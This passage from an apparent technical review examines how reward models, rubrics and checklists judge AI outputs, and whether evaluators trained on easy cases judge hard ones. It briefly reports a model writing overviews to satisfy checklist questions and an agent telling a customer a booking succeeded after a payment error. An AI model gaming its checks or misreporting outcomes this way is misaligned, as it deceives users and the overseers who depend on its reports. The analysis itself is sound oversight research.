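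The version without principles still gets 67.4% of the pairs right. Ten different language models wrote the test responses, and a response from a stronger model is probably better under most principles. Knowing the principle therefore adds 14.5 points, much less than one might infer from the headline figure of 81.9%.

### How RABench decides which ranking is right

These numbers come from RABench, a benchmark that Yu and colleagues built themselves. They took prompts from an existing benchmark, including chat, mathematics, code and safety questions, and told the ten models to answer each prompt in line with a given principle. The same four models that had labelled the training data then scored and ranked the answers.

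An algorithm merged the four rankings by finding the longest part of any one model's ranking in which enough models (three of the four, for example) agreed on the order of every pair. Suppose one model ranks four answers A, B, C, D. Three of the four models agree on the order of A, B and C, but the four split evenly over whether C beats D. The algorithm drops D, and the reference ranking is A, B, C.

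Two people then checked whether each merged ranking reflected the principle, and Yu and colleagues kept only the rankings that both approved. That left 1,002 rankings, or 31,806 pairs.

This procedure limits what a score on RABench can show. RewardAnything learned from the same four models that wrote the reference rankings. If all four tend to credit an answer with "clear structure" because it has headings and bullet points, RewardAnything can pick up that habit in training, and the benchmark will then count it as correct. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 have a different advantage, since each helped to set the reference on which it was later tested. (Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same advantage and still reached only 72.8%.)

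The human check should remove the more obvious shared mistakes, but approving a ranking is easier than producing one, and people may accept a ranking because it looks plausible. The two checkers gave the same verdict 89% of the time, which overstates their agreement because much of it could be due to chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was a moderate 0.57. Together, these figures imply a chance agreement of about 74%, as expected if each checker approved roughly 85% of the rankings.

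The check also limits RABench to items that people could judge, or at least believed they could. That's reasonable for principles about tone and jargon, but the check wouldn't help with a principle like soundness, where the checkers might make the same mistake as the models.

### From written feedback to principles

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback, breaks a rater's free-text comments into separate criteria that a response either meets or fails. The comments came from a public dataset of 40,821 samples, each with a prompt and two responses. Up to three people had written a paragraph about each response.

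The conversion goes as follows:

1. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, reads a comment and lists the principles it mentions. For each one it quotes the relevant words and records whether the response satisfies the principle: yes, no or partially. If a rater writes that some code solves the problem but could use more comments, the model might record "inline comments: no".
2. A program checks that the quoted words plausibly come from the comment. This removes 2.2% of the principles, which the model had probably invented. Wang and colleagues also drop "helpfulness", because every comment in the dataset opens with an overall verdict on it.
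3. They drop principles marked "partially" (13.8%), since one rater's "partially" may be another's "mostly".
4. They keep a principle only if the other raters' comments on the same response contain one with a similar meaning, as measured by a model that turns phrases into vectors. "Accuracy" and "correctness" can therefore match.

The last step, by far the strictest, cuts 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. Merging the matching ones leaves 33,000, with 1,414 different wordings. More than half are single words, such as "clarity". Three volunteers compared 126 extracted principles with the original comments, and their majority verdict agreed with the extraction in 88.9% of cases.

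Wang and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to answer Yes or No, given a prompt, a response and a principle. The reward is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers:

$$d = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$$

If the model gives Yes a probability of 0.88 and No a probability of 0.12, the reward $d$ is about 2. UniEval's score $s$ is the same quantity on another scale, $s = 1/(1 + e^{-d})$. A second, slower version, built on Qwen3-32B, writes out its reasoning before it answers.

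They tested both versions on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, benchmarks that mostly concern whether a response is correct. For comparison, they trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on the same prompts and responses, using preferences between the two responses.

| Evaluator | RM-Bench, % | RM-Bench, hard pairs, % | JudgeBench, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5 | 64.2 | 68.9 |
| RLBFF, one-word answer | 83.6 | 80.5 | 76.3 |
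| RLBFF, with reasoning | 86.2 | 83.4 | 81.4 |
| RewardAnything | 83.1 | 81.5 | 62.6 |

(Yu and colleagues had reported 86.4% for RewardAnything on RM-Bench. Wang and colleagues trace the difference to an average taken over individual samples, where the benchmark calls for an average over subject areas.)

Each hard pair sets a correct, concise response against an incorrect one that is longer and more elaborately formatted. This is a real example of the pair that nobody had judged in the two-feature model, with correctness on one side and appearance on the other. The Bradley-Terry model picked the correct response in 64.2% of the hard pairs, and the one-word RLBFF evaluator did so in 80.5%. On the easy pairs the Bradley-Terry model did slightly better, 89.2% to 85.5%, as one would expect if it relied partly on appearance. Stating the criterion therefore appears to help an evaluator choose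 correctness over appearance, at least when "appearance" means length and formatting. However, the two evaluators also learned from different kinds of feedback, which may explain part of the difference.

The way Wang and colleagues chose the principles for testing gives a reason for doubt. They gave the evaluator a different principle for each category of question, which they describe as the one that best fits the category. For mathematics it was "correctness of answer". For the reasoning questions in JudgeBench it was "ethical compliance", which has no evident connection with whether reasoning is right. The one-word evaluator scored 74.5% on those questions with that principle and 69.4% with "accuracy of information". JudgeBench has only a few hundred items across four categories, so the difference could be chance. But an evaluator that finds correct reasoning at least as well when told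 to look for ethical compliance can't be relying much on what the phrase means. Using "accuracy of information" for all of JudgeBench lowered the overall score from 76.3% to 70.9%, so part of the headline result depends on the choice of wording.

Wang and colleagues also built PrincipleBench, a benchmark for principles other than correctness. It has 487 pairs of responses in which three people all agreed that one response satisfied a criterion, such as relevance or absence of repetition, and the other did not. The one-word evaluator chose the right response in 91.6% of pairs. The Bradley-Terry model, which cannot take the principle as input, chose it in 89.5%. A general reward model apparently nearly always prefers the response that people judge to satisfy the criterion, so this benchmark provides very little evidence about whether an evaluator follows a principle.

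RewardAnything reached only 73.5% on PrincipleBench, and it did poorly on JudgeBench too. This is partly because evaluators that compare responses side by side are held to a stricter rule, under which they must choose correctly in both orders to get credit. On JudgeBench, RewardAnything was right 77.1% of the time when the better response came first and 65.1% when it came second. Evidently, an evaluator given a stated principle can still be influenced by the order of the responses.

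None of these results tests new principles the way RABench does. Wang and colleagues withheld no principles from training, and "clarity", "accuracy" and "relevance" are the most common words in their training set. Their evaluators show that a network can learn many named criteria from people's comments, but provide much less evidence about unfamiliar criteria.

### A test in which no answer is generally better

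Zhou and Li (2026) report much weaker results in *RMGAP*. They tested 24 reward models, including general language models prompted to act as evaluators, on choosing the response that fits what a particular user wants. The best one chose correctly among four responses 49.27% of the time.

The benchmark has 1,097 sets, each of which starts with an ordinary prompt. Language models wrote four responses to it that varied in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another language model then compared the responses and wrote four new prompts, each of which suits exactly one of them. In one example, the task is to define armed robbery. A request for a precise legal definition fits the short, formal response, and a request for an explanation at a community safety workshop for teenagers fits the long, casual one. Each prompt also comes in two paraphrases.

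The best evaluator's 49% in the RMGAP test and RewardAnything's 82% measure different things. The 49% is for picking the best of four responses, which requires the evaluator to rank the right response above all three others. On single pairs, the best model in the RMGAP test was right 69.97% of the time, and that is the fair figure to compare with RewardAnything's 82%. If three comparisons at 70% were independent, all three would come out right only 34% of the time, so 49% is better than the pairwise figure would suggest.

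General quality is also worth nothing on RMGAP. Each of the four responses is the right one for one of the four prompts. An evaluator that always ranked the responses in the same order, whatever the prompt, would therefore get exactly 50% of the pairs and 25% of the best-of-four choices. On RABench, the version of RewardAnything trained without principles got 67.4%. We can put the two results on the same footing by calculating the performance gap recovered, with these baselines and a perfect score as the ceiling:

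$$\text{RABench: } \frac{81.9 - 67.4}{100 - 67.4} \approx 0.44 \qquad\qquad \text{RMGAP: } \frac{69.97 - 50}{100 - 50} \approx 0.40$$

The calculation is rough, because the baselines are of different kinds and neither benchmark's labels are good enough for 100% to be a realistic ceiling. Still, it removes most of the apparent contradiction, because in both tests knowing the criterion gets the evaluator somewhat less than half of the way from ignoring it to applying it perfectly.

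RMGAP is harder than RABench in some respects. A RABench principle states what to reward, whereas an RMGAP prompt often only describes a situation, so the evaluator has to work out, for example, that teenagers at a workshop would want plain language. Zhou and Li didn't test RewardAnything or the RLBFF evaluators, and most of the 24 models they did test had no special training in following stated criteria, so their result isn't evidence against that training. The largest models they tested were DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, and stronger models exist.

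Some of the errors may come from flaws in the benchmark. Language models wrote the prompts and responses and did most of the quality control, while people inspected a random 20% of the sets. Zhou and Li acknowledge that the rankings of reward models might change if people wrote the text.

The paraphrases point to a separate weakness. Zhou and Li counted how often an evaluator ranked the four responses identically under all three wordings of a prompt. The best conventional reward model managed this 57.95% of the time. Qwen3-235B, which had the highest best-of-four score, managed it only 16.34% of the time. The measure is harsh, because it also requires a stable order among the three wrong responses, for which there is no correct order. But an evaluator that grasped the preference should not depend this much on the phrasing. A developer who writes one sentence about soundness would have to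 wonder what scores a slightly different sentence would have produced. (A longer rubric might help, though putting a criterion into words has limits of its own.)

### Unfamiliar criteria and criteria that people cannot judge

People could easily have judged the unseen criteria in these experiments. Anyone can tell whether a reply is understandable, whether an answer avoids jargon, or whether an explanation would suit teenagers. On such criteria the evidence is fairly encouraging. A developer who wants scores for a new stylistic preference can often write it down and collect only enough ratings to check the result. (Training a policy on the scores is a more demanding use, because it can magnify whatever errors remain.)

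RM-Bench and JudgeBench come closest to testing what people cannot judge, since some of their questions are hard enough that an ordinary rater might choose the wrong answer. The RLBFF evaluator with reasoning chose correctly 81.4% of the time on JudgeBench, but it probably didn't learn to do so from the raters' comments alone. Wang and colleagues note that such evaluators usually start from models already trained to do well at mathematics, coding and logic, where correctness matters most. The evaluator may therefore be able to work out the answer itself, so that the words "correctness of answer" only have to link its score to that existing ability. Evaluators have much less ability of this kind to draw on when judging experimental plans, because few plans come with a known verdict on whether they were sound.

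Requiring people to agree makes these benchmarks trustworthy, but it also removes the cases that would show whether an evaluator is judging if a response meets a criterion or if it *seems to people* to meet it. RABench keeps a ranking only if two people approve it, PrincipleBench keeps a pair only if three people agree, and RLBFF keeps a principle for training only if every rater who commented on the response mentioned something like it. In most of the remaining material, the two coincide, so the scores cannot show which one the evaluator is judging.

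The successes show that evaluators can apply unfamiliar criteria that people could have judged, but not yet that they can apply a criterion on which people are systematically wrong. Testing this would require pairs of experimental plans in which specialists preferred the plan whose measurements turned out to be unable to detect the effect. If an evaluator told to "prefer the plan whose measurements could detect the effect" usually chose the other plan, it would be applying the principle better than the people who wrote it. If it did well on ordinary pairs but sided with the specialists on these, it would have learned to apply the words as people do, including their mistakes.

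## How much of human judgment can be written down as criteria?

The principle "prefer the plan whose measurements could detect the effect" covers only part of what makes a plan sound. A specialist also checks the plan's controls and assumptions, and she may distrust it for reasons she can't name. The developer can add principles about controls and assumptions, but not about reasons that nobody can state. Where people have already judged many cases, researchers can estimate how much of that judgment the written principles miss.

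### From stated criteria to a score

A constitution is a list of general principles that apply to every output. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model reads two outputs and one principle, then picks the output that fits the principle better. These picks train a reward model, as human raters' choices would. How much each principle counts in the final score depends on the picks, and nobody writes it down.

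A checklist is a set of yes-or-no questions, usually about one particular request. A rubric is a list of criteria, often with weights. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, compute a rubric's total as

$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i b_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $b_i$ is 1 if the output meets it and 0 if not. A program decides $b_i$ for criteria such as length, and a language model decides it for the rest. A small rubric for the experimental plans might look like this:

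| Criterion | Weight | Plan A | Plan B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States which result would count against the hypothesis | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Includes a control condition | 25 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses a sample large enough to detect the expected effect | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| Names the plan's main weaknesses | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Fits within forty pages | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | 100 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Plan A wins even though it has no control condition, so its result may be impossible to interpret. The developer could fix this by rejecting any plan without a control, but would first have to notice that the weighted sum scores such plans too high.

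General criteria cause a different problem, because most good outputs meet them and get nearly the same score. Li and colleagues had language models compare pairs of excellent answers and write extra criteria that distinguish the best ones. For example, "Is the code correct?" might become a question about unusual inputs and running time. They trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on the same medical questions, one with the original rubrics and one with the new ones. The first scored 47.7 on the medical benchmark HealthBench, and the second scored 62.1. HealthBench also scores answers by rubric, so the gain shows better performance on stated criteria but is weaker evidence of improvement on anything the rubrics omit.

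### A checklist for every request

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes reinforcement learning from checklist feedback, a method that generates a new checklist for each request. A language model that turns a request directly into a checklist tends to restate the request in pieces, so four small models first write answers of varying quality. A 72-billion-parameter model then reads these answers, lists the ways an answer could fail, and turns each into a yes-or-no question with a weight from 0 to 100. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, the questions were whether the text was in Spanish and whether the translation was accurate and complete.

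The large model then grades an answer on each question 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the method averages the grades. If a program can also check the question, its result counts as 0 or 100 and is averaged with the model's grade. The answer's score is the weighted average over all questions. One answer to the Spanish request was a string of fragments in several languages. The program accepted it as Spanish, but the model gave it 0. Without a checklist, the same model had given it 100 because it contained the correct translation.

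The experiment applied this to 130,000 requests from real conversations, without any human ratings of the answers, and used the scores to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by direct preference optimisation.

| Source of training signal | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
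| Same large model, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Only the checklists improved results on every benchmark. The large model's judgments were of little use without them, so the gain came from splitting the question into parts. But IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench all test whether an answer meets explicit requirements, which is what a checklist contains. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare whole answers, and the conventional reward model did better on both, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, so the paper's title is too broad.

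The checklists in the experiment also left out requirements that nobody had thought to state. In early trials the model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, apparently because an overview could satisfy the checklist questions. To prevent this, the researchers added an item to every checklist requiring the answer to address the request directly and in a suitable tone. Checklist scores also did poorly on the safety part of RewardBench, which tests whether an evaluator picks the better of two answers. They were right 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for the Skywork model. A likely reason is that a checklist drawn from a harmful request lists what would fulfil it, and the request doesn't include the requirement that the model refuse.

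### Programs, rubrics and direct learning compared

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of people's judgment stated criteria can capture. It uses 317 million judgments and 2.8 million texts, which come from seven domains and make up 42 prediction tasks. The judgments, none of which were made for the study, are decisions by gatekeepers (such as whether a conference accepts a paper), selections by experts (such as prizes), and votes by a community (such as upvotes on a story).

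For each task, Spangher and colleagues try to predict the judgments in three ways:

- The verifiable model uses only programs, which check things like whether code passes its tests.
- The articulated model adds criteria that a language model scores, such as whether every step of a proof is justified.
- The full model is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained directly on the texts and the judgments. One version also reads the criterion scores, and the study uses whichever version predicts better.

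They measure each model by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5. The articulable share of the preference is then

$$\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{articulated}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}$$

The articulable share is the performance gap recovered by the articulated model, with guessing as the baseline and the full model as the ceiling. For upvotes on short stories, the programs reach 0.609, the articulated model 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Guessing scores 0.5, so the articulable share is 0.165/0.292, or 57%. The same calculation for the programs gives a verifiable share of 37%. The articulability gap is the full model's score minus the articulated model's, and the verifiability gap is the articulated model's score minus the programs'.

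Full models exist for 28 of the tasks. Their published scores give the following shares, with anything above 100% counted as 100%:

| Domain | Tasks | Articulable share, median (range) | Verifiable share, median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 5 | 92% (72–100) | 61% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 91% (74–95) | 68% |
| Journalism | 4 | 88% (68–95) | 55% |
| Law and policy | 2 | 86% (85–88) | 65% |
| Humour | 5 | 85% (68–96) | 30% |
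| Creative writing | 5 | 66% (27–100) | 38% |
| Academic papers | 3 | 61% (58–64) | 36% (two tasks) |

Humour has the lowest verifiable share, but people's taste in jokes is fairly easy to state. Two of the strongest criteria for joke upvotes are whether the joke misdirects the reader before a reveal and whether people would want to share it. No simple program can check these, but a language model can estimate them.

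The share also varies within domains. The 27% in creative writing is for predicting which posts moderators remove from four forums with different rules, and criteria work much better within a single forum. Across domains, experts' selections are the easiest to capture in stated criteria and community votes are the hardest. For academic papers, the share is 64% for conference highlights, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. The gap also tends to grow with the number of people behind each judgment. Spangher and colleagues relate this to the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which people acquire by taking part in a group and cannot fully put into words. However, the number of people largely depends on the kind of judgment, so the two findings are not independent.

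Two people also read texts that the full model rated highly and the articulated model did not. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or a novel idea. These qualities are easy to name, but it is hard to say in advance what will count as a good twist.

### Could the gaps be errors of measurement?

The gap would be too large if the search had missed useful criteria. Spangher and colleagues combined several automatic search methods, and they estimate the value of what remains with capture-recapture, a technique that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. If many of the criteria proposed in the last round of searching are new, many more probably remain. The bound on their value is

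$$G \cdot \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

where $G$ is the improvement in AUC that the search has brought and $\mu$ is the share of the last round's proposals that were new. For story upvotes, $G$ is 0.015 and $\mu$ is 0.367, so undiscovered criteria should add at most about 0.009. This assumes that searches find the more valuable criteria first.

The bound is less reliable than the main text suggests. Spangher and colleagues tested it by cutting searches short and checking how much the later rounds added. It held at all 30 points tested according to a footnote, but at only 18 according to an appendix. Five of the ten clear failures came before the search had produced any gain, when the bound is automatically zero. Criteria from other published search methods also improved on the team's own by more than the bound in at least nine of 13 tasks. A more cautious ceiling adds the bound to the best result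 once those criteria are included. On these 13 tasks, it lowers the estimated average share that criteria fail to capture from 38% to 21%. For story upvotes, it raises the articulated model's 0.665 to 0.712, still well below 0.792.

Poorly worded criteria or a weak judge could also widen the gap. Optimising the wording added at most 0.05 to the AUC, and an ideal judge would add an estimated 0.031 at most.

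The full model might instead perform better because it uses features unrelated to quality, such as an answer's position on the page or the standard formatting of a press release. To find these features, the team scrambled the words of each text, since a criterion that still predicts success after scrambling can't depend on the argument. They also compared texts that shared a suspect feature, and asked a language model whether the feature reflected the quality of the work or only its context. They then subtracted the part of the full model's score that the suspect features could predict.

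After this correction, the full model still beat the articulated criteria in only three of 13 tasks. Its score fell from 0.792 to 0.737 on story upvotes and from 0.884 to 0.773 on citations, where it was just above the cautious ceiling of 0.766. Spangher and colleagues regard the other ten results as uninformative because the correction also removes real quality that correlates with a suspect feature. For example, longer stories may also be better. The comparison also appears to leave the articulated model's score uncorrected. Both points are fair, but they leave the size of most gaps uncertain. The evidence for a substantial gap is strongest for popular fiction.

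Spangher and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for what the full model learns beyond the criteria. This is weaker evidence than measuring tacit knowledge as people hold it, which they don't claim to have done. They also trained each full model only once. No expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the study, and a good handmade one might do better. But the researchers chose and weighted their criteria using thousands of known judgments. A developer who writes a rubric for soundness has none, so these shares may overstate what she could achieve.

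Predicting which answer people will prefer is also different from predicting which answer is better. On a mathematics forum, automated checks of correctness barely predicted which answer the asker accepted (an AUC of at most 0.55), while criteria such as whether the argument was brief and clear predicted it better (about 0.65). What the full model learns beyond the stated criteria may include good taste as well as fashion or error.

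### Rubrics that are too generous

A language model that applies a rubric often passes failed work that reads well. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) try to correct this using known outcomes. They had an AI agent handle simulated retail and airline customers, and a program checked the final database to see whether each attempt had succeeded.

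RubricForge starts with a general rubric and has a judge apply it to transcripts of these attempts. It then gives a language model the cases that the judge got wrong, along with the true outcomes, and the model rewrites the rubric to describe visible signs of success or failure. After several rounds, RubricForge keeps the version that agrees best with the outcomes of a separate set of transcripts. At test time, the judge receives only the transcript and the rubric.

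Of 52 failed attempts in the test, the judge passed nine with the general rubric and six with the new one. That is a third fewer, although the abstract describes the reduction as roughly half. In one of the three additional failures the judge caught with the new rubric, the booking tool had returned a payment error, but the agent told the customer the booking had gone through.

Three cases are too few to establish an improvement, and the difference in overall agreement was not statistically significant (p = 0.248). The judge, a model with 7 billion parameters, rejected eight of the ten successful attempts under either rubric. It was right 77% of the time with the new rubric, less than the 84% it would have scored by rejecting everything. On a second benchmark, which simulates online shopping, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 of 47.

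RubricForge's idea is more promising than its result. It writes criteria using attempts that look successful but are known to have failed, which are the cases where correctness and appearance differ. But someone has to know the outcome of each attempt, and for experimental plans that usually means running the experiment.

### Inspection, coverage and transfer

A developer can show the plan rubric to a specialist, who may notice that it omits measurement error. She can add that criterion, change a weight, or trace a low score to the items that caused it. Quinn and colleagues removed their criteria one at a time. Removing the item on whether the agent had fulfilled the request raised false passes from six to seven, while removing most of the others changed nothing. This kind of inspection is limited because reading a criterion doesn't show how the judge interprets it.

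Stated criteria also carry over to new material fairly predictably. The criterion "includes a control condition" applies to a chemistry plan as well as a psychology plan. A model that learns directly from judgments carries over everything it learned, including features that nobody chose. Training on the Skywork reward model's preferences raised the AlpacaEval score by 11 points but lowered the scores on IFEval and FollowBench. A developer could hardly have predicted this from the reward model's parameters. Spangher and colleagues tested each full model on new texts from the task it was trained on, so the full models' lead over the stated criteria may not carry over to other tasks.

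Within a task, that lead does affect which output wins. Spangher and colleagues compared the two models on 16 tasks where people had chosen among several texts, and the full model picked the human choice more often in 13 of them. When the models picked different papers as likely to be highly cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the articulated one. Giving the full model the criterion scores as well as the text can also help. This raised its AUC for conference highlights from 0.594 to 0.639, though in seven of 26 tasks the combined version did worse than the text-only one.

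Nobody has rated any of the experimental plans, so direct learning isn't yet an option for them. A developer could start with a rubric, then ask specialists for overall verdicts on a few dozen plans and compare these with the rubric's totals. Some of the differences would reveal criteria that the rubric lacks. Others would come from the specialists' mistakes, and she would need evidence besides their verdicts to tell the two apart.

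## Do evaluators trained on easy cases judge hard cases correctly?

Specialists presumably make fewer mistakes about short, routine plans than about long, ambitious ones. A developer could collect verdicts only on the plans that specialists judge well, train an evaluator on those verdicts, and use it to score the rest. The evaluator would then be applying the same criterion to harder plans. Most experiments of this kind use mathematics or exam questions, because the experimenter knows the answers to the hard cases and can keep those answers out of training.

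### Why judging might carry over better than solving

Checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. A solver that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, completes a four-step solution without error 81% of the time, and a twelve-step solution only 54% of the time. It also has to work out which steps to take. An evaluator is given the steps, and many of them resemble steps in easier problems. An evaluator that has learned to spot a wrongly simplified square root in a short solution can probably spot one in a long solution too.

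This argument is weaker when hard cases need a kind of step that no easy case contains. It fails when the flaw isn't in any step, such as a missing control condition in an experimental plan.

### Scoring answers and scoring steps

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested the idea on MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. They treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. They trained policies and evaluators on the easy problems and tested them on MATH500, a sample of 500 problems from all five levels. The models were 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, a language model for mathematics.

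The study used two main kinds of evaluator. An outcome reward model learns from whole solutions, each labelled by whether its final answer is right. A process reward model learns from individual steps, each labelled correct or incorrect by a person or by an automatic estimate. It gives step $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being correct, and the developer has to combine these into one score. Sun and colleagues used either the minimum or the product:

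$$S_{\min} = \min_i p_i \qquad\qquad S_{\text{prod}} = \prod_i p_i$$

If three steps get 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the solution scores 0.2 by the first formula and 0.16 by the second. With either formula, one bad step gives the whole solution a low score, which suits mathematics.

On test sets where guessing would be right half the time, the process model told correct steps from incorrect ones 80.4% of the time, and the outcome model did so 64.3% of the time. The outcome model was better at telling whether a whole solution had reached the right answer, scoring 71.7% to the process model's 63.5%. An evaluator trained on both kinds of label scored 79.8% on steps and 74.4% on whole solutions.

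Outcome models also helped on hard problems, which matters because step labels are expensive. Sun and colleagues found that their outcome model agreed more with the process model than with the final-answer labels it had been trained on, probably because recognising correct steps is easier to learn than working out the answer.

### Choosing among solutions

The simplest use of such an evaluator is to re-rank many solutions to the same problem, for example by best-of-n selection. The natural baseline is majority voting, which picks the most common final answer without an evaluator. Weighted voting adds up the evaluator's scores for the solutions that reach each answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

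In one level 5 problem, a robot travels a kilometre in 2.5 hours and crosses a hallway in 90 seconds, and the question is how many metres long the hallway is. The correct answer, 10, got 99 votes, but 139 went to 36, which comes from mixing up the units. The evaluator gave solutions that answered 10 an average score of only 0.24, but it gave those that answered 36 an average of 0.08. The scores added up to 23.7 for 10 and 11.3 for 36, so weighted voting chose the correct answer.

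With 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34-billion-parameter policy and evaluator reached 52.5% on MATH500. The same policy scored 24.8% with one solution per problem and 46.0% by majority vote over 256 solutions. Most of the improvement therefore came from voting, and the evaluator added about 6.5 points at most.

These are totals over all five levels. Sun and colleagues report that weighted voting had a larger advantage over majority voting on the hard problems, which is the best evidence in the study that the evaluator's judgment carried over to them. But they trained all their re-ranking evaluators only on easy problems. Without an evaluator trained on hard problems for comparison, it isn't clear how much this reduced accuracy.

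Their programming experiment gives a better idea of this. They trained a policy and an outcome reward model on introductory questions from the APPS dataset, then had the evaluator pick one of 16 programs for each test question. We can calculate the performance gap recovered, with a randomly chosen program as the baseline and a perfect choice among the 16 as the ceiling. For the 34-billion-parameter models:

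| Questions | Random program correct, % | Evaluator's pick correct, % | At least one of 16 correct, % | Gap recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Introductory (100) | 19.0 | 30.0 | 44.0 | 0.44 |
| Interview (300) | 5.3 | 10.7 | 18.3 | 0.42 |
| Competition (100) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 0.17 |

The evaluator chose almost as well on interview questions, one level harder, as on the introductory ones it was trained for. There is too little data to say how well it judges competition questions, two levels harder. The drop there depends on a single extra correct answer, and the 7-billion-parameter models showed no drop at all (0.29, 0.44 and 0.50).

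### Training on the scores

Sun and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter policy by reinforcement learning, which raised its MATH500 score from 28.8% to 34.0% in the best case. The best earlier result, from a model trained on problems of all levels, was 33.0%. They present this as evidence that supervision on easy problems can produce a policy that does well on hard ones.

The scores by difficulty don't support that reading very well. The published percentages imply that MATH500 has 238 easy problems and 262 hard ones. In the table, PPO is proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and DPO is direct preference optimisation.

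| Training after the first stage | Easy, % | Hard, % | All, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| PPO on easy problems, true answers | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
| PPO on all problems, true answers | 50.8 | 13.4 | 31.2 |
| PPO on all problems, evaluator's scores and true answers to easy problems | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| DPO on easy problems, evaluator's scores and true answers | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
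| DPO on all problems, evaluator's scores and true answers to easy problems | 49.6 | 10.7 | 29.2 |

The rise from 28.8% to 34.0% amounts to 26 more problems solved, 23 of them easy and three hard. A gain of three on the 262 hard problems could easily be chance.

It isn't clear that scoring the hard problems helped, either. DPO scored 34.0% on hard problems when trained without any, but only 10.7% when the researchers included them. The score also fell, to 12.2%, when they supplied the true answers to the hard problems, so the evaluator may not have caused the drop. The PPO comparison is more encouraging, since the policy solved 42 hard problems after training with the evaluator's scores and 35 after training with true answers to every problem. The scores may have helped because a policy that rarely solves a hard problem learns little from feedback that its answer is wrong, whereas step scores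 indicate where it went wrong.

Sun and colleagues also used answers to some hard problems, which a developer wouldn't have. They decided when to stop training by checking accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five levels.

### How much do easy examples achieve?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that solvers trained on easy problems often do well on hard ones. Sun and colleagues had started from the view that such solvers often fail. Hase and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 on school science questions, high-school and college science and mathematics questions, trivia that requires combining several facts, and arithmetic word problems. They defined difficulty by six human measures, including school grade, expert rating and number of reasoning steps, and one model-based measure.

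They measured the performance gap recovered, but with a different baseline. They tested the same model on hard questions without training, after training on easy questions, and after training on hard questions. Training on easy questions usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap between the untrained model and the one trained on hard questions, sometimes with only ten easy examples in the prompt.

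The study is mostly about answering questions, but one of its methods is close to training an evaluator. A linear classifier uses the language model's internal activations for a question and one possible answer to score that answer, then selects the answer with the highest score. This method gave similar results.

Hase and colleagues think that the easy examples brought out knowledge the model already had from pretraining. If so, the difficulty of the examples matters little as long as they make clear that the task is to answer correctly. This would also explain why easy data can be the better purchase. When they assumed that labels for hard questions cost twice as much as labels for easy ones, easy data more often than not gave better performance on hard questions for the same money. Easy data also did better when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. A developer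 whose specialists often misjudge ambitious plans could therefore do better by asking them to judge only routine plans.

Training examples helped less when they were much easier than the test questions. On college questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%. Hase and colleagues also could not rule out that Llama-2 had seen some of the test questions in pretraining, in which case it may have memorized some of the hard answers.

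### Hard for people or hard for models?

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They ignored human opinions of difficulty and worked from the recorded answers of thousands of language models on a public leaderboard. They used the Rasch model from educational testing, which gives the probability that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly as

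$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $\beta_i$ is the question's difficulty. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a model competing against a question. A question is difficult if even able models tend to get it wrong.

In one study, researchers sorted each of six datasets by difficulty and divided it into ten equal groups. They fine-tuned a model on one group at a time and tested it on the other nine, repeating this with seven Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning helped most on the groups closest in difficulty to the training group, and helped less as the difference in difficulty grew. When the difference was large, the fine-tuned model sometimes did worse than before fine-tuning.

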